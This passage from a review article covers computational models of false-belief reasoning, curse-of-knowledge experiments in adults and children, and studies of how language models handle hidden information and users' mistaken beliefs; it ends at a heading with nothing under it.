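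Researchers could get the missing half from the twin story by also asking why the other boy went to the right box. The story and the two options would stay the same. Each boy is equally likely to be the one who left, so uncertainty about who saw the move would not favour either version.

Even without that question, the children's wrong answers differ from those of a model such as Mistral-7B, which gave the reality answer to both versions of most backward BigToM stories. A child with the same tendency would assume that the twin at the empty box knew where the ball was, and would say that he had stayed to play with it. The 17 children who had failed both predictions should then have scored far below 50% on the twin questions, but they scored 58%. These children had named the object's real location in the prediction tests, but they mostly seemed to guess when they had to choose an explanation.

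The facts did interfere when children explained the action in their own words. In Perner and colleagues' second experiment, 61 of the 100 wrong explanations mentioned what the character wanted or where the object was. Choosing between two explanations may have helped children by turning their attention from the object to what each twin had been doing. BigToM's two options both name the contents of the pitcher, so they do not help a model in this way.

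## Three computational models of why false belief comes later

Psychologists have to infer children's reasoning from their answers in experiments. Researchers can inspect every step of a computational model, although a model that makes the same mistakes as children may make them for different reasons. Three such models give different explanations for why false beliefs are harder to reason about than true ones: the complexity of the theory a child needs, the child's experience of where people search, and the amount of information a child has to keep track of.

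### Choosing between two theories of belief

Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, treat the child as a rational learner choosing between two theories. In the copy theory, beliefs always match the facts, so if Sally's toy is in the box, she believes it is in the box. In the perspective theory, her belief depends on whether she saw the toy move. If she didn't, she usually keeps her old belief, but with probability γ she comes to believe the toy is in the new place, perhaps because she forgot where she left it or her sister told her about the move.

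The theories agree about how beliefs lead to actions. If Sally wants her toy, she goes where she believes it is. There is a small chance, ε, that she wants something else, and then she is equally likely to go to either place. When the toy has moved and Sally has missed it, the theories therefore predict:

P(new place | copy theory) = 1 − ε/2

P(new place | perspective theory) = γ × (1 − ε/2) + (1 − γ) × ε/2

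Goodman and colleagues assume that the learner starts out unsure of both chances but expects them to be low, with averages of 1/11 for ε and 1/6 for γ. If Sally didn't see the move, the copy theory predicts with 95% probability that she will look in the new place, while the perspective theory predicts with 80% probability that she will look in the old one. If she did see it, both theories predict the new place with 95% probability. So even a learner with the better theory should be a little less sure about a false belief than about a true one, because Sally may have found out about the move some other way.

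A rational learner might still prefer the copy theory at first because it is simpler. The perspective theory has an extra adjustable number, γ, which spreads its predictions over many possibilities. Goodman and colleagues simulate the learner's experience in batches of 27 searches for an object that has moved. In 20 of them, the person saw the move and looks in the new place. In six, the person missed the move but looks in the new place anyway, since parents often seem to know things they could not have seen. In the remaining one, the person missed the move and looks in the old place.

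A simplified calculation with this mix shows how the preference changes. Suppose ε is known to be 10%, so that people go where they believe the object is 95% of the time, and the learner initially treats every value of γ as equally likely. The 20 searches by people who saw the move are then equally probable under both theories, so only the other seven affect which theory the learner prefers.

Under the copy theory, the probability of those seven searches is 0.95⁶ × 0.05, or 3.7%. Under the perspective theory, it depends on γ. If γ is 90%, the probability is 5.7%, higher than under the copy theory. If γ is 50%, it is 0.8%, and for low values it is almost zero. The average over all values is 1.9%, about half the copy theory's figure. The perspective theory fits these searches better at its best value of γ, but many other values fit them badly, so the searches favor the copy theory overall.

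With more experience, a learner can tell from the searches which values of γ are plausible, so not knowing γ in advance matters less. Each search in the old place is also strong evidence against the copy theory, which can explain it only by an unusual desire. The table shows the odds for a learner who starts with no preference between the theories.

| Batches of experience | Searches after an unseen move | Odds |
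|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 to 1 for the copy theory |
| 2 | 14 | 1.7 to 1 for the copy theory |
| 4 | 28 | About even |
| 10 | 70 | 9 to 1 for the perspective theory |
| 20 | 140 | About 470 to 1 for the perspective theory |

In the full model, the learner must also estimate ε. The 20 other searches then support the perspective theory, because they show that people nearly always want the object, which makes an unusual desire a less plausible explanation.

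The calculation also shows a problem with the model. The perspective theory overtakes the copy theory only because the learner comes to think that γ is high. After ten batches, the perspective theory predicts that someone who missed the move will look in the *new* place about 85% of the time, so a learner who applied it to Sally would still fail the test. Goodman and colleagues calculate the theory's correct prediction using the low starting value of γ. To pass after all this experience, the learner would have to not only adopt the perspective theory but also treat Sally's case as different from everyday life, perhaps because the story gives Sally no way to find out about the move.

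The model is more convincing about explanations. If Sally goes to the old place, a copy theorist must conclude that she wanted something other than her toy. A copy theorist would also give the reality answer to both versions of a backward BigToM question, whatever the character did. In the story about the twins and their ball, a child with the copy theory would have to guess, because if seeing makes no difference to belief, the child can't tell from a boy's choice of box whether he had left the room. The children who failed both of Perner and colleagues' prediction tests did perform close to chance.

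Goodman and colleagues tested the model on 49 children aged 3 and 4, four of whom they excluded for failing a memory question. Each child heard two false-belief stories from picture books, predicted where the character would look, saw what happened and tried to explain it. In one book the character looked in the old place. In the other he went straight to the new place although he had not seen the move, which they call the "psychic" outcome.

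Fifteen children predicted the new place in both books and 20 predicted the old place in both. The other ten switched from the new place to the old one after the first book had proved them wrong. Children who had predicted the old place and then saw the psychic outcome did not switch. The model predicts this asymmetry because the copy theory gives a search in the old place a probability of only 5%, while the perspective theory gives a search in the new place a probability of 20%.

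The children's explanations also differed as expected. Children who always predicted the new place mentioned desires more often ("well, that's where she wants to look"), while those who always predicted the old place more often mentioned what the character believed or could have found out ("I think he heard his sister going over there"). But the ten who changed their predictions explained them much as the first group did, so they may have learned where the character goes without yet adopting a new theory. Neither book had a true-belief version, which could have shown whether a child had simply started naming the old place.

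### Learning from where people search

In *A constructivist connectionist model of transitions on false-belief tasks*, Berthiaume, Shultz and Onishi (2013) object that Goodman and colleagues' learner only has to choose between two ready-made theories. They wanted a model that would develop the two kinds of prediction by itself, so they used a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units.

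The network has nine input units. Four stand for the place where an object starts, four for the place where it ends up, and one for whether a person, the agent, is watching. Four output units show how strongly the network expects the agent to search in each place. Nothing in the network stands for a belief, and it learns only from examples of searches.

In the examples, agents who are watching usually search where the object ends up, and agents who are not watching usually search where it started. To allow for forgetting and distraction, one search in seven goes to a wrong place. Berthiaume and colleagues also included twice as many examples with a watching agent as without one. Their design gives these totals:

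| Agent | Object | Examples | Searches where the object now is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Moves or stays | 672 | 576 |
| Not watching | Stays | 84 | 72 |
| Not watching | Moves | 252 | 12 |
| All | | 1,008 | 660 |

The object's current location therefore correctly predicts 65% of the searches, and its starting location only 45%. A learner who could use only one of these clues would do best to expect people to search where the object is now.

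The networks did this at first. Berthiaume and colleagues measured each network's "error" for a search in a given place, which is lower the more strongly the network predicts that search. The table shows the average error for tests with two places, before and after the networks gained a hidden unit (an extra unit between the inputs and the outputs).

| Network | Condition | Error for search where the object is | Error for search in the empty place |
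|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden unit | True belief | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| No hidden unit | False belief | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| One hidden unit | True belief | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| One hidden unit | False belief | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Without a hidden unit, the networks predicted that the agent would search the object's actual location in both the true-belief and false-belief conditions, as 3-year-olds do. With a hidden unit, their predictions were correct on average in both conditions, but less decisive in the false-belief condition.

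The hidden unit helps because it can respond to a combination of inputs, which lets one clue change the effect of another. The task requires this because the correct rule is to rely on the object's present place if the agent is watching and on its starting place if she is not. Without the hidden unit, each input can only raise or lower the prediction for a place by a fixed amount. If the object being in the box makes a search there more likely when the agent is watching, it does so by the same amount when she is not.

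The program adds a hidden unit whenever the network's errors stop shrinking, so the researchers did not decide when the change would happen. They also looked inside five of the 56 networks. Before the change, these networks sorted the examples mainly by where the object ended up and made little use of the unit for watching. Afterwards, they sorted them first by whether the agent was watching. The change was more gradual than the averages suggest, because no network passed every test with one hidden unit. Training continued until the networks had between six and nine hidden units.

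This model supports the argument from frequency, which holds that if most people a child sees have true beliefs, the child should learn to expect true beliefs. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) had assumed this expectation as a default and proposed that a child must inhibit it to pass a false-belief test. The network learns the default from its examples and overcomes it without a separate inhibition mechanism.

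A further simulation shows how much the result depends on the mix of examples. When Berthiaume and colleagues used equal numbers with and without a watching agent, the present place and the starting place each predicted 55% of searches. Networks without a hidden unit still did well on true beliefs, but on false beliefs they had no preference between the two places. True beliefs were still easier, but the networks seemed to guess about false beliefs instead of making the 3-year-old's systematic error. The researchers adopted the two-to-one mix because the equal one did not produce that error.

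The two models assume very different mixes of experience, and nobody had measured which is realistic. Goodman and colleagues assume that someone who misses an object's move searches in its new place six times out of seven, while Berthiaume and colleagues assume this happens once in 21 times. A network trained only on Goodman and colleagues' mix would be unlikely ever to predict the old place. Recordings of what young children see people do would help decide between these assumptions. Language models learn from text, where the proportions of true and false beliefs may be quite different from those in everyday life.

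In a harder version of the false-belief task, the character wants to avoid something, such as a box with a sick kitten in it. Children pass this version later than the standard one. With four places, the networks learned the tasks in the same order, passing the standard task with three hidden units and the avoidance task with six. With only two places, they learned both tasks at once, even when the training contained twice as many examples of people approaching an object as avoiding one. Berthiaume and colleagues conclude that avoidance is harder because it usually leaves several correct places to choose from, not because it is rarer.

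The result also depends on the learning method. With backpropagation, the most common way to train neural networks, the same examples produced neither the early error nor the later success. These networks had 32 hidden units from the start and stopped improving within the first 100 passes through the examples. The tests also copied Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment with 15-month-olds, but the change from error to success that the model reproduces appears in the spoken answers of children more than two years older.

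In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, Wang and Leslie report that the eye movements of both preschoolers and adults show a bias towards attributing one's own, true belief to other people. They regard this bias as a rational starting assumption that is part of mature reasoning about minds. Its presence in adults fits the argument from frequency. It doesn't fit a network that ends up matching the searches in its examples, because a default that experience simply replaces should be absent in adults.

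Averages over many children or networks can also hide how individuals change. *Can Changes in Inhibitory Control Explain Child-Level Theory of Mind Development?* applies a model based on Leslie's default to children who took the Sally and Anne test repeatedly as they moved from failing to passing. It reports that a child's age gave no direct information about this change, although age predicts group scores well.

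### Keeping track of two possible worlds

A third approach starts from what a reasoner has to represent. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) writes the Sally and Anne story in dynamic epistemic logic, a formal language for describing how events change people's beliefs. A "world" in this logic is one complete way things could be. For each character, arrows lead from a world to the worlds the character would consider possible in it. In the drawing below, an asterisk marks the actual world.

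```
Before the move
   [marble in basket]*
   Sally and Anne consider only this world possible.

After a move that Sally misses, the marble is in the box. Anne considers only that location possible. Sally considers only the basket possible, and she believes that Anne does too.

After a move that Sally sees
   [marble in box]*
   Sally and Anne consider only this world possible.
```

Sally's arrow from the actual world shows what she believes. In the middle drawing, it leads to a world where the marble is in the basket, so her belief is false. Anne's arrow from that world shows what Sally thinks Anne believes.

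The true-belief version needs one world and two arrows, one for each character, while the false-belief version needs two worlds and four arrows. This is the simplest form of the argument from size, which is that representing someone who is mistaken requires a second world and representing someone who shares the reader's view of the facts requires almost nothing extra.

The logic produces the second picture by pairing worlds with events. It represents the move as two possible events, "the marble goes into the box" and "nothing happens". Anne sees the first, while Sally, who is outside, believes the second. Pairing the single starting world with each event gives two new worlds, one with the marble in the box and one with it still in the basket. Sally's arrow leads from the box world to the basket world because she thinks nothing has happened.

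In Bolander's first version of this rule, the description of the move specified that Sally did not notice it. Even if Sally stayed in the room and watched, the logic still implied that she believed the marble was in the basket. This version therefore passed the false-belief test but failed the true-belief one, as would a responder that always gives the original-state answer. Bolander corrected this by adding statements about who can see whom and making the arrows depend on them.

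The corrected rule complicates the argument from size. It always pairs the starting world with both events, so it creates two worlds even when Sally watches. The only difference when she watches is that no arrow leads from the actual world to the second one, so the reasoner can discard the second world. The false-belief version is larger only after the reasoner does this, and updating takes about the same work in both versions.

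The count also depends on the format. A reader could keep a list with one entry for the marble's place and another for where Sally thinks it is, which makes two entries whether she is right or wrong. The true-belief list is shorter only if the reader leaves out Sally's entry and assumes that her belief matches the facts. A reader who does this and forgets to add the entry when Sally is mistaken would give the reality answer. *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL* (Gattinger, 2019) encodes the same story in formulas so that a computer does not have to store each world explicitly. The number of worlds in a drawing is therefore a poor measure of how much a mind or a language model has to store.

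Bolander offers the logic as a way for machines to reason about beliefs, not as an account of human thinking. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put such a system on a humanoid robot. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, question whether logics of this family suit real reasoners, because these logics rest on idealised assumptions, such as that people believe everything that follows logically from their other beliefs.

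### How hard belief reasoning can become

Many cognitive scientists suspect that reasoning about other minds is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no brain or computer could solve large cases. To make this suspicion precise, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, define the problem as deciding whether a statement such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is true after a given sequence of actions from a given starting situation.

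They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the input. If these problems are as hard as researchers generally believe, no method can solve every case in reasonable time.

The proof turns logical puzzles into stories. A puzzle with *m* statements that can each be true or false becomes a sequence of *m* actions. The actions multiply the worlds into 2ᵐ groups, one for each combination of true and false statements (more than a billion when *m* is 30). Answering a question about beliefs then solves the puzzle.

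To find out where the difficulty comes from, van de Pol and colleagues examined seven features of a problem, including the number of characters, the number of actions and how deeply the beliefs are nested. They found one combination that keeps the problem manageable. If each action involves at most *e* possible events and there are *u* actions, the time needed is at most:

eᵘ × a polynomial in the length of the input

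So the problem is tractable as long as both *e* and *u* are small. It can be hard even when the question concerns only what one character believes about the world, so limiting the nesting of beliefs is not enough. It can also be hard with few characters, a short question and few events in each action, if the number of actions and facts can grow. Van de Pol and colleagues left 14 of the 128 possible combinations of features undecided. In *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, Bolander and Lequen (2022) showed that two of these are tractable and the other 12 are not.

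Sally's story is small by these standards. It has four actions: Sally puts the marble in the basket, Sally leaves, Anne moves the marble, and Sally returns. With two events per action, the number of worlds could grow by a factor of at most 2⁴ = 16, and a reasoner needs only two worlds after discarding the unreachable ones. Bolander's formalisations of false-belief tasks never use more than four events in an action.

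Longer stories are not necessarily much harder. If Anne moved the marble 30 times while Sally was outside, the general limit would allow over a billion worlds. But a reasoner who discarded unreachable worlds after each move would never need more than two, one for where the marble is and one for where Sally left it. The worst case occurs only if the actions keep creating new possibilities that somebody still has to consider.

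A proof of hardness describes how the work grows as problems get larger without limit, not how long a particular small problem takes. Small inputs to a hard problem may well be manageable, as van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) also point out in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Experiments would have to determine whether everyday social life keeps the number of events and actions small. The proof also covers the general procedure for updating beliefs, true or false, so it gives no reason to expect Sally's story to be harder when she misses the move than when she sees it.

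## How one's own knowledge interferes with judging another's belief

Anyone who hears the story of Sally's marble knows where the marble is, and has to set that knowledge aside to predict where she will look. If setting it aside is what makes false beliefs hard to judge, adults should have this difficulty too, even though they have long understood that people can be wrong. Adults rarely fail a test as simple as Sally's, so psychologists look for this effect, called the curse of knowledge, in how confident adults are and how long they take to answer.

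### Vicki's violin

In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom measured how confident participants were about where someone else would look for an object. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin, then rearranges the four containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

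In every version of the story, Vicki believes that the violin is in the blue container. Only what participants knew about its actual location varied. Some read that Denise had moved it to "another container", some to the red one, and some to the purple one.

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times, with 3,074 people in total. The table shows the average chance, in per cent, that participants gave to the red container. The last column averages over participants in all seven repetitions.

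| What participants knew | Birch and Bloom | Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| The violin is in another container | 23 | 21 |
| The violin is in the red container | 34 | 26 |
| The violin is in the purple container | 19 | 21 |

In the original experiment, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised that container's rating by 11 points and lowered the blue container's from 71% to 59%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no clear effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults when there is also a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it. For example, Vicki might return to the spot where she left her violin.

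Birch and Bloom originally found an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, almost as large as comparable effects in children of 3 and 4. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt estimate the effect at 0.20. With about 50 people in each group, Birch and Bloom would have had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. In *Replication of ‘The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs’*, Bridgers and Frank tested 225 people online and found no reliable effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container.

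Even the small effect may not be purely a curse of knowledge. In one of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container gave a 31% chance that Vicki would look in the red one, compared with 22% from people who did not know where the violin was. Another group read only that Denise had rearranged the containers. This was in effect a true-belief version, because the violin was still in the blue container. This group gave the red container 29%, which was not reliably lower than the 33% from people who knew the violin was inside it. Much of the doubt about where Vicki would look seems to come from the rearranged containers, whether her belief is true or false.

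### What it costs to keep a false belief in mind

*Is Belief Reasoning Automatic?* (Apperly, Riggs and colleagues, 2006) reports how quickly adults answered questions about a false belief. They watched videos of a man moving an object between boxes while a woman was present or absent. They had to keep track of the object, and occasionally they answered an unexpected question about where it was or where the woman thought it was. They were slower to answer about her false belief than about the object's location, but there was no difference when the researchers had told them beforehand to track her beliefs too. Adults apparently don't work out a false belief automatically, but they can do it in advance if they expect to need it.

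Some psychologists think that people attribute true beliefs by default, which would make true beliefs easier to attribute than false ones. Back and Apperly (2010), in *Two sources of evidence on the non-automaticity of true and false belief*, extended a method used to study false beliefs to true beliefs and concluded that people don't attribute either kind automatically.

Remembering what someone else believes takes mental effort, even after working it out. In experiments reported in *The cost of thinking about false beliefs* (2008), adults read a sentence about a man's belief, such as "He thinks the object on the table is red", and a sentence stating a fact. In the false-belief condition, the fact contradicted the belief: the object on the table was really blue. In the control condition, the fact was about a different object, on a chair. Participants then judged whether a picture correctly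 showed the man's belief or the real situation. The sentences stated both the belief and the fact, so participants didn't have to infer either.

Participants had more trouble when belief and fact conflicted, even when the sentences were presented more slowly. This difficulty appeared in most cases for pictures of the man's belief, and consistently for pictures of reality. Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2009), in *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development*, point out that a curse of knowledge would not produce this pattern, because it should interfere only with judgements about the belief. Instead, the belief and the facts each seem to interfere with judgements about the other. This gives a second reason why false beliefs might be harder than true ones, since a true belief doesn't conflict with the facts. However, the experiments compared false beliefs with unrelated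 ones, so they do not show how much harder false beliefs would be than true ones.

Adults can also know what someone else sees and still fail to use that knowledge. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, which Apperly, Samson and Humphreys describe, participants moved objects around a grid for a speaker who could not see some of them. When the speaker asked for "the large cup", only the participant could see the largest one. Participants often looked at that cup first, and sometimes picked it up, although they had enough time to work out that the speaker couldn't mean it. The same happened when the speaker had a false belief about the hidden object.

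### Telling a bias from a missing concept

A person who has the concept of a false belief but suffers from the curse of knowledge should do better on a false-belief test when she doesn't know the facts, whereas a person who lacks the concept should fail whether or not she knows them.

Apperly, Samson and Humphreys describe a man, WBA, who fits the second description. After damage to his right frontal lobe, he scored below chance on a video version of Sally's test, usually giving the reality answer as 3-year-olds do. He then took a test in which he had to find a hidden object using a clue from a woman whose belief might be true or false. He scored above chance on this test, where he didn't know the object's location when he had to work out that she was mistaken. Three patients with damage to a different region did not score above chance on it, so their problem cannot have been difficulty holding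 back what they knew.

In *Children Are Cursed*, 3- to 5-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when they themselves knew more than that person, and the younger children did so more. If children simply assumed that everybody shares one view of the world, they should also make mistakes when the other person knows more. *When Knowledge Is a Curse* draws on parallels between children's and adults' mistakes to suggest that this bias from one's own knowledge, rather than a new concept of mind, may explain much of what changes with age.

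*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether knowing where an object is makes it harder for children to predict where someone with a false belief will look for it. The study included 230 children aged 3 to 6. In the stories, Sally puts her ball in one of four containers and leaves, and Ryan moves it to another. The experimenter told the child where Ryan had hidden it in half the stories and said that nobody knew in the other half. According to the researchers' statistical model, 3-year-olds had a 26% chance of correctly predicting Sally's search when they knew where the ball was, about the same as guessing (25%), and a 58% chance when they didn't. Older children had a 50% to 60% chance either way.

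Ghrear and colleagues conclude that 3-year-olds understand false beliefs as well as 5-year-olds do, and that the usual test mainly measures resistance to the curse of knowledge. The result is hard to explain if 3-year-olds cannot predict that someone will search in an empty place. But when nobody knows where Ryan hid the ball, Sally's container is the only one that the story definitely connects with the ball, so a child could name it without considering what Sally believes. That child would be wrong in a true-belief version, where Sally would watch Ryan hide the ball but the child still wouldn't know where it went. The older children's scores are also low for their age, which suggests that using four containers made the test hard for reasons other than belief.

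Ghrear and colleagues doubt that weak self-control fully explains the curse of knowledge. They think people wrongly assume a fact is obvious to everyone because they process it easily themselves. They cite experiments in which children learned the answers to factual questions and estimated how many other children would know them. The children overestimated only when the answers were familiar to them. If the only difficulty were holding back their own knowledge, they should have overestimated for unfamiliar answers too.

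### The violin experiment on language models

In a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a written version of Vicki's story. The names, objects and colours varied across 1,350 trials, and GPT-5 ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100% in every condition, so being told where the violin was had no effect. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when it was not told where the violin was and about 77% when it was, the opposite of the effect a curse of knowledge would have. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35%.

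Not knowing the violin's location helped WBA and the 3-year-olds but made GPT-4o worse. When GPT-4o did not know the location, 70% of its responses answered as if the question were where the violin might be. When it did know, it usually either answered correctly or put 100% on the container that now stood where the blue one had been. GPT-4o-mini also tended to say where the violin could be, whether or not it knew the location.

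Yongsatianchot sees GPT-5's lack of bias as a mismatch with human reasoning that could make it worse at predicting how people judge one another. But this comparison uses the 11-point bias from 2007, and the larger replication found a bias of about 5 points. GPT-5 and people differ more in confidence. Even when people didn't know where the violin was, they gave the red container more than 20%, while GPT-5 was certain that Vicki would look in the blue one. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict people's ratings for the blue container, it predicted 80% to 85%, but the actual ratings were 59% to 71%.

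GPT-5 may also have recognised the kind of test it was taking. Mentions of research findings appeared in 46% to 62% of its written reasoning about how people would respond. A model can easily avoid the bias if it has learned the textbook answer to a false-belief story, so a perfect score here is weak evidence of how it would do on stories that look less like a psychology experiment.

### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

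In many computer games, a program records who is present, what each character can hear and which languages each one speaks. A language model that voices a character receives this record, which includes things the character cannot know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models leave this information out of the character's dialogue. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. When a companion asks about the conversation, the character, voiced by Google's Gemma-4-31B, mentions the mirror and the warehouse.

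A reply might name the right place by luck, so each of Zhang's 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact, for example with another object in another place. The score is:

net use = share of replies that name their own scene's fact − share that name the twin's fact

A model that always guesses "the basement" is right in one version and names the twin's fact in the other, so the guesses cancel out. A score of 100 points means that every reply revealed its own scene's fact and none named the twin's.

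Zhang tested 11 open-weight models, none larger than 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 points for English speech that the character could not hear. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise in the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the fact. Models often revealed the fact without being asked for it. Net use was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said.

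Most of the models could identify what the character could perceive. When asked separately whether the character understood the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was still 68 points. For hearing, two models often misread the record, which accounts for part of the 72 points. Some replies contain both the correct judgment and the failure to apply it: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

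The hidden facts also affected the actions that models chose for their characters. When four of the models chose between two places for their character to search, changing the hidden fact to point to one place made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose it. GPT-3.5 made a similar error on BigToM, predicting that characters would act on changes they had missed.

Zhang's results fit the everyday meaning of a curse of knowledge, but they differ from Vicki's case in two ways. First, the models mostly judged correctly what the character knew but then failed to use that judgement, as did Keysar's participants with the cups and the models in SimpleToM. Second, the characters lacked knowledge rather than holding a false belief. The right response to the companion was "I don't know", so the scores do not measure how well a model works out what someone falsely believes.

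#### Size, maker and format

Larger models did not always do better. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use for speech in an unknown language rose from 14 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 83 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Net use may be lower in the smallest models partly because they understand less of a foreign sentence. Among Google's Gemma-4 models, net use rose from 13 points in the smallest to 70 in the 12-billion-parameter model, then fell to 46 in the largest.

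Most proprietary models did far better. The table shows net use, in points, when the companion asked directly what had been said.

| Model | Speech in an unknown language | Speech out of hearing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
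| Average of the 11 smaller open-weight models | 82 | 87 |

When the character could hear and understand the speech, the proprietary models reported it about 99% of the time, so they were not just declining to answer. These controls serve the same purpose as a true-belief version, because a model that always answered "don't know" would fail them. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 26 points, measured with low reasoning effort, fell to 3 with high effort.

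Small changes in format had large effects on some models. Gemma-4-31B gave away nothing about unheard speech in one format, but changing only the layout of the game's record raised its net use to 62 points, and to 96 on a new set of scenes. Changing the description of the character raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68. When Zhang combined four such changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A good score in one format therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid giving away unheard speech in another. Similarly, adding one sentence reversed GPT-4's gap on BigToM.

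Zhang suggests that the models learned this habit from fiction, where writers translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what characters fail to notice. Net use was only 6 points lower when models wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. This result fits Zhang's suggestion, since an author knows everything in the scene, but it does not show where the habit came from.

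#### Reasoning and filtering

Turning on written reasoning did little for most of the open-weight models. Across the seven that Zhang compared, average net use stayed about the same for unknown languages and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with unknown languages, going from 63 to 89. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the character did not understand the speech, but still gave the content away in its reply.

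Having the model first list what the character could perceive and then answer from that list helped more. This cut net use by 65% and barely reduced what the character said when a translator made the speech understandable. The method worked only if the list was accurate, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists when the speech was in a language the character didn't know.

In the most reliable method, the program removed whatever the character could not perceive and gave the model only what the character could still observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Average net use across speech, hidden actions and private messages fell from 61 points to zero, and characters used the facts they were allowed to know as often as before. This is a good solution for a game designer, but it does not test whether models can reason about belief without interference, because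 a model cannot repeat a fact it never received. WBA, by contrast, still had to work out that somebody was mistaken after the researchers had hidden the facts from him.

### When the user is the one who is mistaken

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked models about beliefs the user had just stated. In one example, the user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis", then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined.

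The researchers collected 500 true statements from fields such as history, medicine and law, and made a false version of each by altering it slightly. From these they built KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief, and tested 15 models on it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about the user's own belief and to the same questions about someone called James.

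| Model | User, true belief | User, false belief | James, true belief | James, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 64.4 | 99.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 74.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 69.0 | 99.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 96.0 | 83.2 | 96.2 | 88.6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 92.1 | 54.4 | 95.6 | 80.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 30 points when the user's belief was false but fewer than 3 when James's was. Reporting that the user is wrong about arthritis takes the same grasp of false belief as reporting that James is, so the model could evidently represent such beliefs and had some other trouble with the user's. It is therefore doubtful that the drop on users' false beliefs is a severe version of the true-minus-false gap, although it looks like one.

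A likely cause is that training for accuracy makes models avoid affirming falsehoods, and a plain "yes" straight after a user's false claim can sound like agreement. Suzgun and colleagues similarly suspect that training examples put factual accuracy ahead of acknowledging what someone believes. Llama-3 70B often began its wrong answers with "That's not entirely accurate", which corrects the claim instead of answering the question.

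Changes in wording support this explanation. When the researchers added that Mary did *not* believe the statement, average accuracy on James's false beliefs rose from 80.6% to 92.1%, perhaps because this made it clearer that the question was about belief. Adding "really" to the question "Do I believe" lowered average accuracy on users' false beliefs from 54.4% to 44.7%, and some models seem to have taken the word as a reason to doubt.

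Reluctance may not explain everything. When a user professed a false belief about the Chinese government lending out dragons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied that the user could believe it, so it misjudged the user's belief as well as correcting it. The average model still did 15 points worse on James's false beliefs than on his true ones, although it could have copied the belief from the previous sentence. Three-year-olds make a similar error when they say that Ellie thinks the cup is blue just after she has called it white, and adults are slower in the experiments with the red and blue objects.

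All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may have changed since. Some of the pattern may come from a tendency to avoid answering "yes" to a question that contains a false claim. Asking whether the user expects knuckle-cracking to cause arthritis or to be harmless would show how much, because the model could then name the user's belief without saying "yes".

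## Tests on which models do worse with true beliefs

Adding one sentence about a character's initial belief to BigToM stories made true beliefs harder for models than false ones. Models also do worse with true beliefs on several tests in which a character watches someone move an object. They can say where the object is now, but they answer questions about the character's belief as if the character had missed the move.

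### How "thinks" changes the answer

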